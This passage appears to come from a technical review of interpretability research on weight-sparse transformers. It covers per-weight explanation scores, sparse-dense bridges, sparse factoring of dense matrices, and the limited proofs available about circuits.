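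A reply to Drori's post suggests letting an adversary choose which discarded nodes to remove and which to leave working. A circuit that works only when a particular combination of nodes is removed would then fail. The idea resembles the use of Morgana to expose codes in select-then-predict models, though nobody has reported trying it on these circuits.

### Explaining one weight at a time

With so few nonzero weights, researchers can try to explain each one without first choosing a task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) investigated which inputs a given weight matters for. Their program sets the weight to zero and finds where in a text the model's predictions change most. It then uses a language model to generate up to 100 short rules from these passages, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

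Two checks score each rule. Let L₀ be the model's normal loss and Δ the rise in loss when the weight is removed everywhere. Let L_rule be the loss when the weight works only where the rule holds, and L_other the loss when it works only where the rule does not hold. Then

recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / Δ

inverse = 1 − (L_other − L₀) / Δ

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it only at `import` and `from` leaves a rise of 0.0001, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, the inverse is 0.1. A rule passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and the inverse is at most 0.25. The rule "always" would pass both checks without explaining anything, so a rule may apply to at most half of the text.

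Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested a sample of nonzero weights from the feed-forward layers of two sparse models and, for comparison, two dense ones. Drori's sparse and dense models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The table gives the share of weights with a passing rule, first on the text used to write the rules and then on new text. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten further samples.

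| Model | Same text | New text | Reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The comparison supports the claim that sparse training makes weights easier to explain, but even in the best model, most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable explanation. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models can be explained, but that count includes the zeros, which make up about 99% of the weights and need no explanation. Part of the gap between sparse and dense models may come from the measurement, because few weights in the dense models have a large effect on their own, and it is hard to find a reliable rule for an effect close in size to the noise.

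The rates also depend on the tools. Switching to another language model changed them by up to 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models did not change. One weight in the circuit for quotation marks scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, because the token alone does not show whether a mark opens or closes a string. With rules that could look back up to eight tokens, it scored 0.83.

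A rule that passes the test specifies when a weight matters, but not what the weight computes. The rules can still reveal detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model responds to numbers in general and has nine nonzero input weights. Separate weights mattered for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

None of this explains the dense models that people use, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse counterpart to an existing dense model. Before each attention and feed-forward block, one "bridge" translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training penalises errors in these translations. It also runs mixed passes, which begin in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and penalises differences between their predictions and the dense model's.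 Each mixed pass crosses only once, because there are too many combinations of sparse and dense layers to train on all of them.

The researchers tested the coupling by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change across a bridge to the dense model. In the first test, they gave the "quote type" channel for a double-quoted string the value it would have for a single-quoted one. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, they changed a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to write a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker. The researchers call these results preliminary.

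The tests show that the dense model contains a direction that affects its choice of quotation mark, but not that it computes this direction with a detector, a type neuron and one attention head, as the sparse model does. The dense model might use several routes at once, or different steps within each layer. Rudin objects to explaining a black box by an imitation for this reason, although the bridges make the sparse model a much closer imitation than one that matches only the final output.

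Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, provide a case where the right answer is known. They limited activations instead of weights, training a small model in which exactly 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer are active at a time. They then trained a transcoder, a stand-in that learns to produce a layer's output from its input, with the same number of units as the real layer. Its normalised error was only 1%. But when they matched each real neuron to the closest transcoder unit, the vectors that the two add to the residual stream had an average cosine similarity of 0.709, where 1 means the same direction. A stand-in can therefore reproduce a layer's output closely while dividing the computation differently among its units. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense layer to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron ended up mixing about 150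 sparse neurons.

Sparse and dense models trained on the same task may not share circuits either. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained versions of one transformer to predict the next step of short logical proofs. When they compared a dense version with one that had 75% of its weights at zero, the circuits' connections overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than random selections would. The attention heads seemed to overlap much more, but no longer did once the researchers broke ties between equally scored heads at random. These models had no bridges between them, and two networks can carry out the same steps in different places, so the result is only a reason to test for a match rather than assume one.

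### Making the dense model itself sparse

Another approach starts from the dense model's weights. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) continued training existing models of up to 7 billion parameters while penalising connections between tokens. In the largest, only 0.44% of the possible attention connections remained active, and the loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. But the training keeps the model's predictions close to the original's and does not require the steps behind them to stay the same, so the sparse circuits explain the new model and not necessarily the original.

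Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace each dense matrix W with the product of two sparse ones, A and B. A matrix that adds up four inputs and sends the total to four outputs has 16 nonzero weights. With one intermediate unit that collects the total and passes it on, eight are enough. In general, the method looks for

W ≈ AB

with a fixed number of nonzero weights in A and B together. It chooses them so that AB gives nearly the same outputs as W on activations from a sample of text. Each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can score and remove units as they would in any other circuit.

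Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. Their circuits needed fewer connections than circuits from transcoders that matched the original equally well, and fitting the replacement took less than 1% of the data. Factoring a matrix exactly into dense parts did not give such small circuits, so the advantage comes from sparsity and not just from adding intermediate units.

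Replacing one matrix leaves the rest of the original model intact, so the explanation is connected fairly directly to that model. Replacing all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 small was harder because the errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero weights further reduced the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained to be sparse from the start. The whole procedure used 20.6 million tokens, while training the sparse model from the start used 2.9 billion.

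This is a large saving, but the sparse model in the comparison had only about 68% of its weights at zero, compared with 99.9% in the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues. The result therefore does not show that factoring can produce circuits as readable as theirs. The further training also rewarded accurate next-token prediction, not agreement with the original GPT-2, so the replacement model could match a loss of 3.44 while reaching its predictions in a different way. Yan and colleagues test whether a circuit preserves the behaviour of the replacement model, so a high score does not show whether the circuit also describes the original.

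### Whether anything has been proved

Nobody appears to have published a proof about a circuit in a weight-sparse transformer. *Compact Proofs* and the work on verified circuits by Hadad and colleagues cover other networks.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, proved claims about models that were built another way and perform a similar task. One model has about 8,000 parameters and closes quotation marks with a circuit of three edges. For all 128 possible inputs, a solver proved that the circuit makes the same choice as a short program, and that neither irrelevant changes to the input nor small disturbances to the final internal vector alter this choice. The solver also proved that each edge is necessary for at least one input.

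Somani then proved the same properties for 1,280 prompts in a model the size of GPT-2 small, but only after changing the model. Among other changes, Somani removed its normalisation steps, replaced attention heads with short programs and adjusted the weights that carry the programs' results. Somani says the proof applies to this constructed model, not the original. For a nearly identical task with brackets, the only circuit that gave exact answers kept all 144 attention heads.

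Gao and colleagues have released their models and circuits, so others could attempt similar proofs about them. Checking the nine edges of the quotation circuit in isolation should be feasible. A proof about the full model would also have to cover the other 32 edges of those four units and everything connected to them.
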